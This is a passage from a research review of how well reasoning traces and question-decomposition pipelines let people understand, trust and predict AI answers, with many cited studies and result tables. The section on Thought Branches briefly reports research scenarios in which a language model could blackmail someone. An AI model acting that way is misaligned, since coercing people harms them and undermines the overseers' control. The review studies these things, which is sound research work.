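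Another approach is to check the steps a model wrote against the documents it had. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 traces from ten models. A step passed if the source text supported it or it followed logically from that text. Of the traces with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The failures on multi-hop questions included invented facts, contradictions of the text, facts attached to the wrong person, and claims that information was missing when it was there.

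Failed steps made up 44% of the total on MuSiQue and 49% on 2WikiMHQA, another multi-hop dataset. Ordinary traces probably contain fewer, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which automated judges disagreed. The labels show whether the source text supports a step, not whether the step is faithful, since a model might have relied on an invented fact.

### Training on wrong steps

The quality of a model's steps can differ from the quality of its answers during training too. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used rules to write two-step traces for questions that come with a supporting text. One step classifies the question, and the other picks out the relevant facts. For example, a question might ask where a man worked while he was also at Haigazian University. The trace should classify the relation between the two jobs as "during"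 and retrieve the sentence about his job at the History Museum of Armenia.

The researchers trained small language models with correct traces, deliberately wrong traces, or no traces. The final answers in the training data were always correct.

| Model and dataset | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
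| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Traces that pointed to the wrong facts produced better answers than correct traces in three of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the models learned the format of the traces but not their meaning. Still, correct traces did better in the other four comparisons, including the one with the largest model.

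Even models trained on correct traces often wrote wrong ones. On bAbI, 71.5% of problems had a right answer after a wrong trace, and 22.6% had both right. The paper's headline figure is the 28% of test problems on which correct traces led to correct answers. That figure is low partly because the models wrote few fully correct traces, so it doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be right when its trace is right.

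The researchers also ran a statistical test and concluded that trace accuracy and answer accuracy were independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists. The test also covered only models trained on wrong traces paired with right answers, which teaches a model to separate the two. The results do show that a single model can produce neat, decomposed steps without needing them for its answer.

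### Right steps with wrong answers

The opposite failure also occurs. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) collects 967 multiple-choice questions that each need four steps. One is about the home country of the author of *Candida*. The answer is the political party founded there as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The steps give Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

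GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step and given the correct answers to earlier steps, had accuracies of 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% on the four steps. If errors at different steps were unrelated, it would get all four right on about 66% of questions, so about a third of traces would contain a mistake despite the high accuracy on each step.

Across the models, direct answers to the whole question were right only about 60% of the time even when the model had answered all four sub-questions correctly. Chain of thought added 21.9 points. Knowing the facts and combining them are partly separate abilities, so checking individual steps can miss a fault in how the system puts them together.

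### Whether the answer follows the steps

A step can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted mistakes, about a third of answers under factored decomposition changed. They also removed everything in a trace after a given step, asked for the answer and checked whether it matched the answer from the full trace. They combined the results for all the cutoff points into one score, which is higher when the answer depends on more of the trace.

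The score was 10.8 for chain of thought, 11.7 for sub-questions and sub-answers written in one pass, and 20.5 for factored decomposition. The question-and-answer format alone made little difference here, although it had made a large difference with planted mistakes. Accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.0% to 85.6% to 81.8%. Answering directly after some worked examples gave 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only part of the benefit of reasoning in steps.

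Another test found no clear advantage for decomposition. The researchers arranged the worked examples so that the correct choice was always "A", then checked whether this biased the model towards "A" on new questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 with the one-pass method. It rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, which the researchers attributed to noise.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also read some of the traces. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes its sub-answers supported more than one answer choice. The model could still pick the right choice, but the trace didn't show why. All these results come from one 2023 model and 1,200 questions. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't check their measures against the model's true reasoning, because they had no direct access to it.

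In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) removed one ambiguity from such tests by choosing tasks where the steps fully determine the answer. In one task, a model answers yes-or-no sub-questions about a claim and then gives a verdict on it. The researchers changed some of the sub-answers so that a different verdict had to follow. Before the change, the verdicts matched the models' own sub-answers on about 72% of claims. The verdicts matched the sub-answers both before and after the change on only about 49% of claims.

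Across twelve open-weight models, the average drop was 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. The models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. Telling them firmly to rely on the edited steps helped little and sometimes made things worse.

When an ordinary program worked out the verdict on the fact-checking task, and the model only had to copy the edited sub-answers into it, the gap fell to 3 points or less. This supports the case for pipelines like ModularQA. Some of the original gap may also have come from models combining the sub-answers incorrectly rather than failing to use them.

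Tests like these mostly examine the whole trace, while others examine single steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes a measure that does both by dividing the trace's total influence on the answer among its steps.

### Correct steps that a reader can't use

All these checks need things an ordinary reader lacks, such as expert-drawn boxes, reference sub-answers or the ability to rerun the system. For the *Candida* question, a reader can work out that there are 35 possible committees. But the last answer is only that Fine Gael was the party founded 35 years before 1968, with no founding date or source. Someone who doesn't know when Irish parties were founded can't tell whether that is right, and would have found "Fianna Fáil", one of the wrong choices, just as plausible. The models also made the most mistakes on the fourth step. Gu and colleagues' annotators spent about 300 hours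 checking the questions and could consult Wikipedia articles, but a user may see only four short questions and answers.

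## Studies that ask readers what they understand, trust and prefer

Some studies show readers explanations and ask how well they understand them, how much they trust the answers, or which of two explanations they prefer. This requires no expert labels or access to the system, and the ratings are the usual evidence that a pipeline's steps help people.

### ModularQA against DecompRC

Khot and colleagues first read some of ModularQA's traces themselves. The system answered 28 of 40 questions correctly, and they judged its reasoning valid for 93% of those 28. The 93% excludes the 12 questions the system got wrong, where a user would most need the trace to reveal the error.

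Crowdworkers compared ModularQA's explanations with those of DecompRC, the only other system that decomposed questions from these datasets. Five workers judged the explanations for each of 155 questions, and the majority decided which system won.

| What the workers chose | ModularQA | DecompRC |
|---|---|---|
| The answer they trusted more | 105 (67%) | 50 (33%) |
| The explanation they understood better | 121 (78%) | 34 (22%) |
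| The explanation they generally preferred | 106 (68%) | 49 (32%) |

The percentages are shares of questions, not of votes. A question counts the same whether three of the five workers chose ModularQA or all five did, so the percentages don't show how strong the preference was.

The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by lowercasing ModularQA's text and rewriting calculator steps in ordinary language. But DecompRC builds its sub-questions mostly from pieces of the original question, while ModularQA writes new ones. Xie and colleagues print both systems' steps for a question about the French name for the war in which the Prussians occupied the Pavillon du Butard.

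| System | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | During what war was the Pavillon du Butard occupied? | What is the French name for the Franco-Prussian War? |
| DecompRC | which war during which the prussians occupied the pavillon du butard? | what is the name the french give to Franco-Prussian War |

ModularQA and DecompRC split the question in the same place and look for the same facts, but ModularQA's version is in better English, which may be why the crowdworkers preferred it. Participants in the study by Xie and colleagues also ranked ModularQA's steps far above DecompRC's, although the two sets of steps were about equally useful for predicting whether an answer would be right.

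Khot and colleagues removed questions that needed yes-or-no logic or a list of answers, which ModularQA couldn't handle. Of the 253 that remained, DecompRC answered 79 in a single look-up, with no chain to show, and ModularQA failed to produce a chain for 12 that DecompRC could decompose. They used only questions for which both systems produced a chain. That makes sense for comparing two decompositions, but because no worker saw an answer without an explanation, the study can't show that ModularQA's steps were better than no steps at all. The 79 questions that DecompRC answered directly could have provided that comparison.

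The researchers also did not report whether the answers that workers trusted more were right. The two systems' F1 scores were within 2 points of each other on the 253 questions, yet workers trusted ModularQA's answer over DecompRC's about twice as often as the reverse. Better answers probably explain little of that advantage. If clearer writing explains it, workers would also put more trust in ModularQA's wrong answers.

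Many studies of explanations have similar gaps, and most papers include no test with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counts 128 papers that tested their claims on people (0.7% of those it covers). Many of these only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable, or compared it with something clearly worse, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. This criticism only partly applies to the ModularQA study, which used DecompRC for comparison, a serious system and the only available rival of its kind.

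### Ratings of four kinds of trace

More recent work compares readers' ratings of a trace with its usefulness to a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace on questions about which jobs or positions a person held at the same time. The first was the raw output of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The second and third were written by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which summarized the R1 traces in under 100 words and also explained the answers afterwards. The fourth was the correct, program-written two-step decomposition from the researchers' earlier training experiments.

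The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each group of 25 only one kind of trace. Everyone saw the same five questions, each with the facts, the model's answer and a trace. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements, and at the end they rated how demanding the task had been.

| Statement or question | Raw R1 | Summary | Explanation written afterwards | Correct two-step trace |
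|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
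| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings would be a whole or half number, so they are probably averages.

Raw R1 traces came last on every measure, and the correct two-step traces came first on every statement about the reasoning. The gap between them is large and statistically significant. But the researchers didn't test the two-step traces against the summaries, and a lead of 4.56 to 4.55 on understanding is negligible. Readers also reported less effort and frustration with the summaries. These results are good evidence that people find short, orderly traces easier to read than long, wandering ones, but weaker evidence that decomposition in particular helps.

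In a fuller paper on the same study, Bhambri and colleagues print traces that the participants saw. One question asks which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was in the European Parliament. The two-step trace classifies the time relation as "during" and quotes the fact that Collard was general secretary from 2018 to 2022. R1's trace also includes Collard's party membership over the same period, goes back and forth between the two, and ends with general secretary as the more relevant answer. The short trace is much easier to read, but it doesn't show that there was another candidate answer. Participants still rated traces of this kind higher than R1's for having no major gaps, at 4.72 against 3.33.

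These ratings also come from a best case, because the program that wrote the two-step traces already had the right answers. When Bhambri and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write such traces itself, it named the right time relation in only 47% of cases and picked the right fact in 79%. Its wrong traces had the same two-sentence form as its right ones, so readers might well have found them just as clear. The participants didn't have to find an error or predict an answer. They rated the statement "I could anticipate the next steps", but the study didn't test whether they could.

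The ranking was very different when the researchers used the traces to train four small language models. Training on raw R1 traces gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models. The correct two-step traces, which people had rated highest, gave less accurate answers than the summaries or the later explanations for all four.

The experiment compared the traces as training data, so it doesn't show that a clear explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the text that models learn from. A pipeline that did this would lose its main advantage, because the text shown to users would no longer be part of the computation.

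### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Ratings matter partly because they don't always match performance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured both in the same experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. The list is a little like a pipeline's trace, because it shows an intermediate result that the reader can check. For example, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon in one case.

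People who worked without the AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only its recommendations and 74% for those who also saw explanations. The 65 people in this last group used both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Preferred overall | 63% | 37% |
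| Participant correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Participant correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals. Still, a designer who followed the ratings would have chosen the type of explanation that was less helpful for catching errors.

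Preferences also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of judging the food. Their accuracy was 64% with either explanation, but this time 62% preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding, whereas people judging food can glance at the list and accept the recommendation. If the same is true of question answering, ratings from people who have to read every step may not apply to users who can skim.

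Participants who saw explanations rated the AI higher for trust and helpfulness than those who saw only recommendations, and they also made better decisions. The ratings were therefore accurate about whether explanations helped, but not about which kind was better for catching mistakes.

Later studies also found mismatches between what people said about explanations and how much the explanations helped them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones and with none. The useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, but the three groups' survey answers did not differ significantly. Lim and colleagues found that the reasoning formats people liked best were not the ones that best helped them check for errors.

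Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs, highlighted the parts that supposedly mattered to a simulated AI, and asked them to predict which of two labels it would choose. With fully correct highlights, people predicted 69% of its choices, and 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the highlights covered only 55% of the right region, people predicted 52.5% of its choices, barely better than guessing, but 37% still agreed that they understood. People's ratings of their understanding tracked the accuracy of their predictions only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a serious problem for ratings of traces, because a user doesn't know in advance whether a trace is correct.

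### What ratings can measure

The best argument for ratings is that performance tests leave out things that matter to a designer. Participants in an experiment are paid to read the explanation, but ordinary users can ignore it. A trace that helps a patient reader find mistakes won't help much if most people stop reading after three lines. The score of 4.65 for mental demand is a good reason not to show users raw R1 traces, even if people might do well with them in a test.

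Willingness to use a system matters for the same reason. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often treat the intention to do something as a prerequisite for doing it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to an AI's explanations, and they recommend using ratings alongside performance measures. Stated willingness is still only a prediction of use, and none of these rating studies followed people to see whether they kept using the system.

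Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, defend subjective measures for a different reason. They cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A test alone would have shown that active classes worked, but not that students might resist them. An explanation could have the same problem if it improves people's decisions but leaves them feeling confused.

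They also suggest that some mismatches arise because researchers ask about the wrong thing. Trust is very different from the ability to predict what a system will do, so they developed a six-item questionnaire about that ability, with items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In a study of 200 people using a program that classified the sentiment of texts, people who scored higher on the questionnaire tended to predict the program's behaviour more accurately, while those who reported more trust tended to predict it less accurately.

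Even this questionnaire could give misleading results. Adding explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how well they predicted it. Making the program more random made people worse at predicting it, but they did not feel that it had become less predictable.

Schuff and colleagues criticize studies that measure a complex attitude with a single untested question, because one answer gives researchers no way to check what the question measures. The ModularQA study used one question each for trust, understanding and preference. Its result for understanding is the easiest to accept, since readers can judge well which of two explanations makes more sense to them. They are much less able to judge which answer deserves their trust, especially when they can't look up the facts.

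## Tests of whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A reader can find an explanation clear and still be wrong about how its steps connect. For instance, someone who misses the link between the two steps in the U2 example might notice a wrong band name but still accept the year.

Such links matter even more in long reasoning text, where a model may try an approach and then drop it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the links between steps in 1,260 traces from five models. In the traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Readers therefore need to know which steps led to the answer to judge which errors matter.

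### Deleting a step to see what changes

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see these links in free-form reasoning text. They treated each sentence as a step and defined dependence by deletion. To find out whether a later sentence (the target) depended on an earlier one, they removed the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the target depended on the deleted one:

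$$s_c \rightarrow s_t \iff M(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the next sentence the model writes after the question $q$ and the steps listed, and $\not\approx$ means that two sentences differ in meaning. At least one sentence must separate $s_c$ and $s_t$, because if the last sentence of the text is removed, the model will write it again.

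The model always output its most likely next word, so only the deletion could change what it wrote. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, out of 10. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change, scores of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers left out the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote reasoning text for 15 school arithmetic problems, and the researchers turned these 30 texts into 50 multiple-choice questions. Participants read a problem and the model's text up to a target sentence, then tried to pick the one of four earlier sentences whose deletion had changed the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

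In one problem, James runs three 60 m sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates how many sprints he runs and how long each one is |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | Proposes to start with the components of the problem |

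The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it already contains the 60 m. C is a filler sentence, but when the researchers deleted it, the model started to plan ("So first, maybe I should find ...") instead of listing the facts. Deleting B did not change what came next, since the distance was still in the problem itself.

The 80 participants, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, although people spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and could earn a bonus for a high score. A scientific or technical background, familiarity with reasoning text, and extra time on a question made no measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of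 the time, so people were often making the same mistake rather than just guessing.

Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The score for Qwen is below chance, so something in those questions probably drew people towards wrong options. There were only about 25 questions for each model, so the difference may come from the particular questions rather than from how the models write.

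### What deletion measures

When people say that a step mattered, they usually mean that the conclusion depends on it. Deletion instead measures whether the model would have written a different sentence at one point in the text. Several of the questions that Levy and colleagues print show how much the two can differ.

In one example, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence about Charleston having four times as many. Their choice was logical, since the calculation needs that fact. It was counted as wrong because the model repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", which the calculation needs just as much.

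Another target is the question "Wait, is that right?", which the model wrote after working out the price of 16 glasses. Deleting the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier, made it move on to the total without checking. No reader could have worked out this influence from what the words mean.

Sometimes the model regenerates what the researchers deleted. In a problem about a download that has to restart, they deleted a proposal to break the problem into parts. The model then generated almost the same proposal at the target's position, where the original text had a question about whether the earlier progress was lost. That question may well have come a sentence or two later, but the method checks only one sentence, so a delay counts as a change. In two other printed questions, the hint closely resembles the deleted sentence. Participants mostly got those right, perhaps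 by matching the words.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also found that models often bring back a deleted idea later in the text. They therefore regenerated the rest of the text many times and used the versions in which the idea never returned. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sentences that set out a plan were hard to remove completely, but doing so had a large effect. Macar and colleagues argue that a single text is a poor basis for causal claims because it is only one of many the model could have written. This objection also applies to the test by Levy and colleagues, which regenerated one sentence per deletion and so cannot distinguish a change that occurred because two wordings were almost equally likely from one that sent the model in a new direction.

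An alternative is to measure a step's effect on the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a quantity called advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text so far, $s$. $Q(s, a)$ is the same probability after step $a$ is added. The researchers estimated both by having the model finish the text 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two sentences expressed similar doubts about a possible mistake, but one had no effect on the probability of reaching the original answer and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

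Advantage isn't quite what readers mean by importance either. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that is good enough at logic to evaluate an expression correctly from any point in its text. A step that works out part of the expression then has an advantage of zero, although the step is necessary for the solution. Probably few sentences in the school arithmetic texts would count as important by this measure, since both models solved every problem.

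The 29% is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand the argument in a reasoning text, and better evidence that reading the text is a poor way to find out what influenced the model. Other experiments support this second conclusion. Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark the links in 31 traces, and the annotators' agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared links of this kind, most of them marked by a language model, with a causal measure from *Thought Anchors* (2025). This measure hides a sentence from the model and records how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. The causal scores were hardly better at finding the links than picking the nearest sentences. The annotators were co-authors who shared a detailed scheme, so ordinary readers might agree less.

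Language models do badly at this kind of reading too. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of steps that was enough for a model to reach the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, could tell needed steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the reasoning model's internal activations were right at least 80% of the time. Removing steps in the order Gemini recommended left a larger set than removing them in random order.

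*State over Tokens* (2025) offers an explanation by treating reasoning text as working state, like the figures someone jots down halfway through a sum. The text has to contain what the next computation needs, but it doesn't have to record how the model worked it out, and different computations could have produced the same words.

### The same test on a pipeline

A pipeline should make the links much easier to see. ModularQA's generator never receives the passage, so it can write diff(2003, 2002) on the services question only because earlier steps supplied the two years. If researchers deleted the step that returned 2002, the generator could not get that year from anywhere else. In the sprint problem, by contrast, the model could still find the 60 m in the question. A pipeline trace also has no "Hmm" or "Okay, let's see" to influence what follows.

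Readers should therefore score far above 29% on pipeline traces in which a sub-answer appears inside a later sub-question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified nearly all of these links between steps when Liu and colleagues gave it the sub-questions and sub-answers, which also suggests that the links are visible in the text.

The prediction is less certain for other traces. In the trace about the British actor, the second sub-question doesn't use the first answer, but deleting the first step might still make the generator produce another question about the film, and the test would count that as dependence. In systems whose last component rereads the full question, deleting a sub-answer might change nothing even though it looks essential in the trace. A reader could also score well on the services question just by noticing that 2002 appears in two lines, without knowing why the system looked up those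 years.

No published study appears to have given readers the deletion test on pipeline traces. The closest is the study by Lim and colleagues, which asks about key and supporting steps in six reasoning formats, one of which uses ordered sub-problems.

### Choosing the right chain

Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Ask to Understand*, ran a simpler test with sub-questions. For each of eight HotpotQA questions with a linking person or thing, they wrote the correct two-step chain by hand and made three wrong chains by swapping in other names from the text. Sixteen graduate students saw the question, the final answer and the four chains, and had to pick the correct chain. Half also saw the sentences that support the answer, and the other half saw sub-questions that the system had generated.

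| Additional information | Correct choices | Average time for all eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting sentences | 65.63% | 981 seconds |
| Generated sub-questions | 85.94% | 543 seconds |

The students with sub-questions were more accurate and took a little over half the time. But the groups were small, getting 42 and 55 of their 64 choices right, and those choices aren't independent because they came from the same eight people answering the same eight questions. If one student had gotten three more questions right, their group's score would have risen by almost five percentage points. Li and colleagues report no significance test or individual scores, so a few unusually careful or careless students could account for much of the difference.

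The sub-questions may also have given the answer away. One question in the paper is how many hypermarkets were operated by the company that bought Euromarché. The system's second sub-question names Carrefour, so a student could pick the chain of reasoning that mentions Carrefour without following it. The comparison group probably took longer partly because it had full sentences to read. No group worked without additional information.

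A larger study with the same design would not show that readers understood the system. The system gets its answers from a network that links names and sentences in the text, while a separate module writes the sub-questions. Both rely on the same component to read the text first, but the network doesn't use the sub-questions to reach the answer. The students chose the chain that a person would use to solve the question, and the system may have solved it differently.

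### Adding structure to raw reasoning

A display can also add structure to reasoning. In *ReTrace* (2025), Felder, Miller and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarize each one. One display showed the phases as blocks and another as a timeline, and users could open any phase to read the original text. Eighteen people each used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

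| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries, from 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
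| Ease of the task, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the structured displays, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the raw text. Time did not differ significantly. Participants' estimates of how much of the text was checking improved more than any other measure in the table, but this result is the least informative because both structured displays showed the share directly. Participants could also draw on Gemini's summaries when they wrote their own.

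Results were mixed for finding the step in the reasoning where the model became confident. The blocks helped two more people than the raw text did, and the timeline helped three fewer. One participant said the displays showed how the steps connected, but no question in the study tested this. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the trace matches the model's underlying computation. Gemini added the phases after DeepSeek-R1 had finished, so they can make the text easier to follow without making it a better guide to what produced the answer.

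## Tests of whether the steps help people predict when the system is right

In forward prediction tests, participants predict either what a system will output or whether its answer will be right, and researchers compare the predictions with what the system did. This puts participants in roughly the position of a user who must accept or reject an answer without knowing the correct one.

### What a fair prediction test needs

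People can score high at predicting when a system is right without using its steps. If the system answers 91 of 100 questions correctly, someone who says "right" every time scores 91% without reading anything. Researchers therefore often use a balanced sample, in which the system got half the questions right and half wrong, so that saying "right" every time scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

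A balance of right and wrong answers also matters when people predict the output itself. Someone who knows that U2 formed in 1976 could predict that the system will answer "1976", and would usually be right if the system is accurate. Their score would then depend on their knowledge of music and not on their understanding of the system. If the system is wrong on half the questions, predicting the correct answer fails half the time.

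Even with a balanced sample, researchers need a control group that judges the same questions without the steps. People may suspect that the system will fail on a long or obscure question, or they may recognize a wrong answer without help.

Another problem is leakage, where the explanation reveals what people are supposed to predict. If participants have to predict the system's answer to the U2 question and the trace ends in "1976", they can copy it and get a perfect score without understanding how the system works.

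Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to deal with all these problems. In it, 32 undergraduates predicted the decisions of two simple classifiers. One classifier judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first studied 16 examples with the classifier's decisions but no explanations, then predicted its decisions on new examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted its decisions on the same new examples again. The test examples had no explanations that could reveal the answers, so any improvement had to come from what people had learned. Participants had to make a prediction for every example, whereas an earlier study had let people skip some, which favours explanations that apply to only a few cases.

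In a second kind of test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw an example and the classifier's decision, then predicted its decision on a slightly altered version of the example. They did this with and without an explanation of the original decision.

Few of the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal tested five methods and grouped the results by type of data and then by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. Only two were statistically significant. LIME, which lists the features that pushed a decision one way or the other, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on altered examples by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. With 20 comparisons, about one would probably look significant by chance.

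Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, but these ratings didn't predict whether they would get the altered example right. A method that combined the other four received some of the highest ratings but improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

None of these explanations was a step-by-step trace, but the controls apply to traces too, and researchers still use them. Baer and colleagues, for example, hid the simulated AI's label while people predicted it.

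### Explanations compared with practice

An alternative to explaining a system is to let people watch it work. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a system that answered questions about photographs. Each participant saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as how many people were there, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly.

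The sample wasn't balanced, so saying "right" every time would have scored 58.3%. People with no experience of the system scored 62.7%. Others were told after each prediction on the first 50 photographs whether the system had been right. On the remaining 50, they scored 13.1 points higher than people who got no feedback.

Explanations made no significant difference to people's predictions, with or without feedback. The researchers tried showing the system's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers), and two kinds of map of the image regions it was using. A program trained on the system's full list of 1,000 answer probabilities predicted its failures with 81% accuracy, so the system did contain some information about when it was likely to fail. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

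Feedback probably helped because the system's answers followed simple patterns. For example, it was bad at counting and tended to answer "no" when asked if it was raining. People can learn such patterns from 50 examples of one question. This would be harder with a system that answers all kinds of questions. A trace might help more there because it concerns the particular answer.

### Clear modules and unpredictable failures

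In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) asked whether a system built from named steps is easier to predict. They used a neural module network that answers questions about computer-generated images of simple shapes. To decide whether there are any spheres to the left of a small gray block, the network might find the block, look to its left and then answer. For each step, the display showed the module, the words of the question it relied on most, and the part of the image it picked out.

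The researchers trained two versions, one that learned to copy module sequences, or layouts, specified by experts, and one that learned its own layouts from only the correct final answers. They compared both with MAC, a leading system that also works in steps and focuses on particular words and image regions, but uses the same general-purpose component at every step.

Crowdworkers rated how clearly they could understand the steps in 200 examples from each system. In the prediction test, the researchers took 100 questions that each system answered correctly and 100 that it answered incorrectly, hid the final answers, and asked workers whether the system would succeed.

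| System | Clarity, from 1 to 4 | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | System's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6% to 61.4% | 96.5% |
| Modules with self-taught layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8% to 69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC, no named modules | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6% to 63.4% | 98.9% |

People's prediction score was lowest for the system with the clearest steps. They clearly predicted successes and failures better than chance only for the self-taught version, the one system whose interval lies entirely above 50%.

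The differences between the systems are much less certain. People scored 8 points higher with self-taught layouts than with expert ones (confidence interval about -2 to 18) and 6 points higher than with MAC (about -4 to 16), so the experiment doesn't establish that any of the three is more predictable than another. The expert-layout version scored a full point higher than MAC for clarity, but people weren't detectably better at predicting when it was right.

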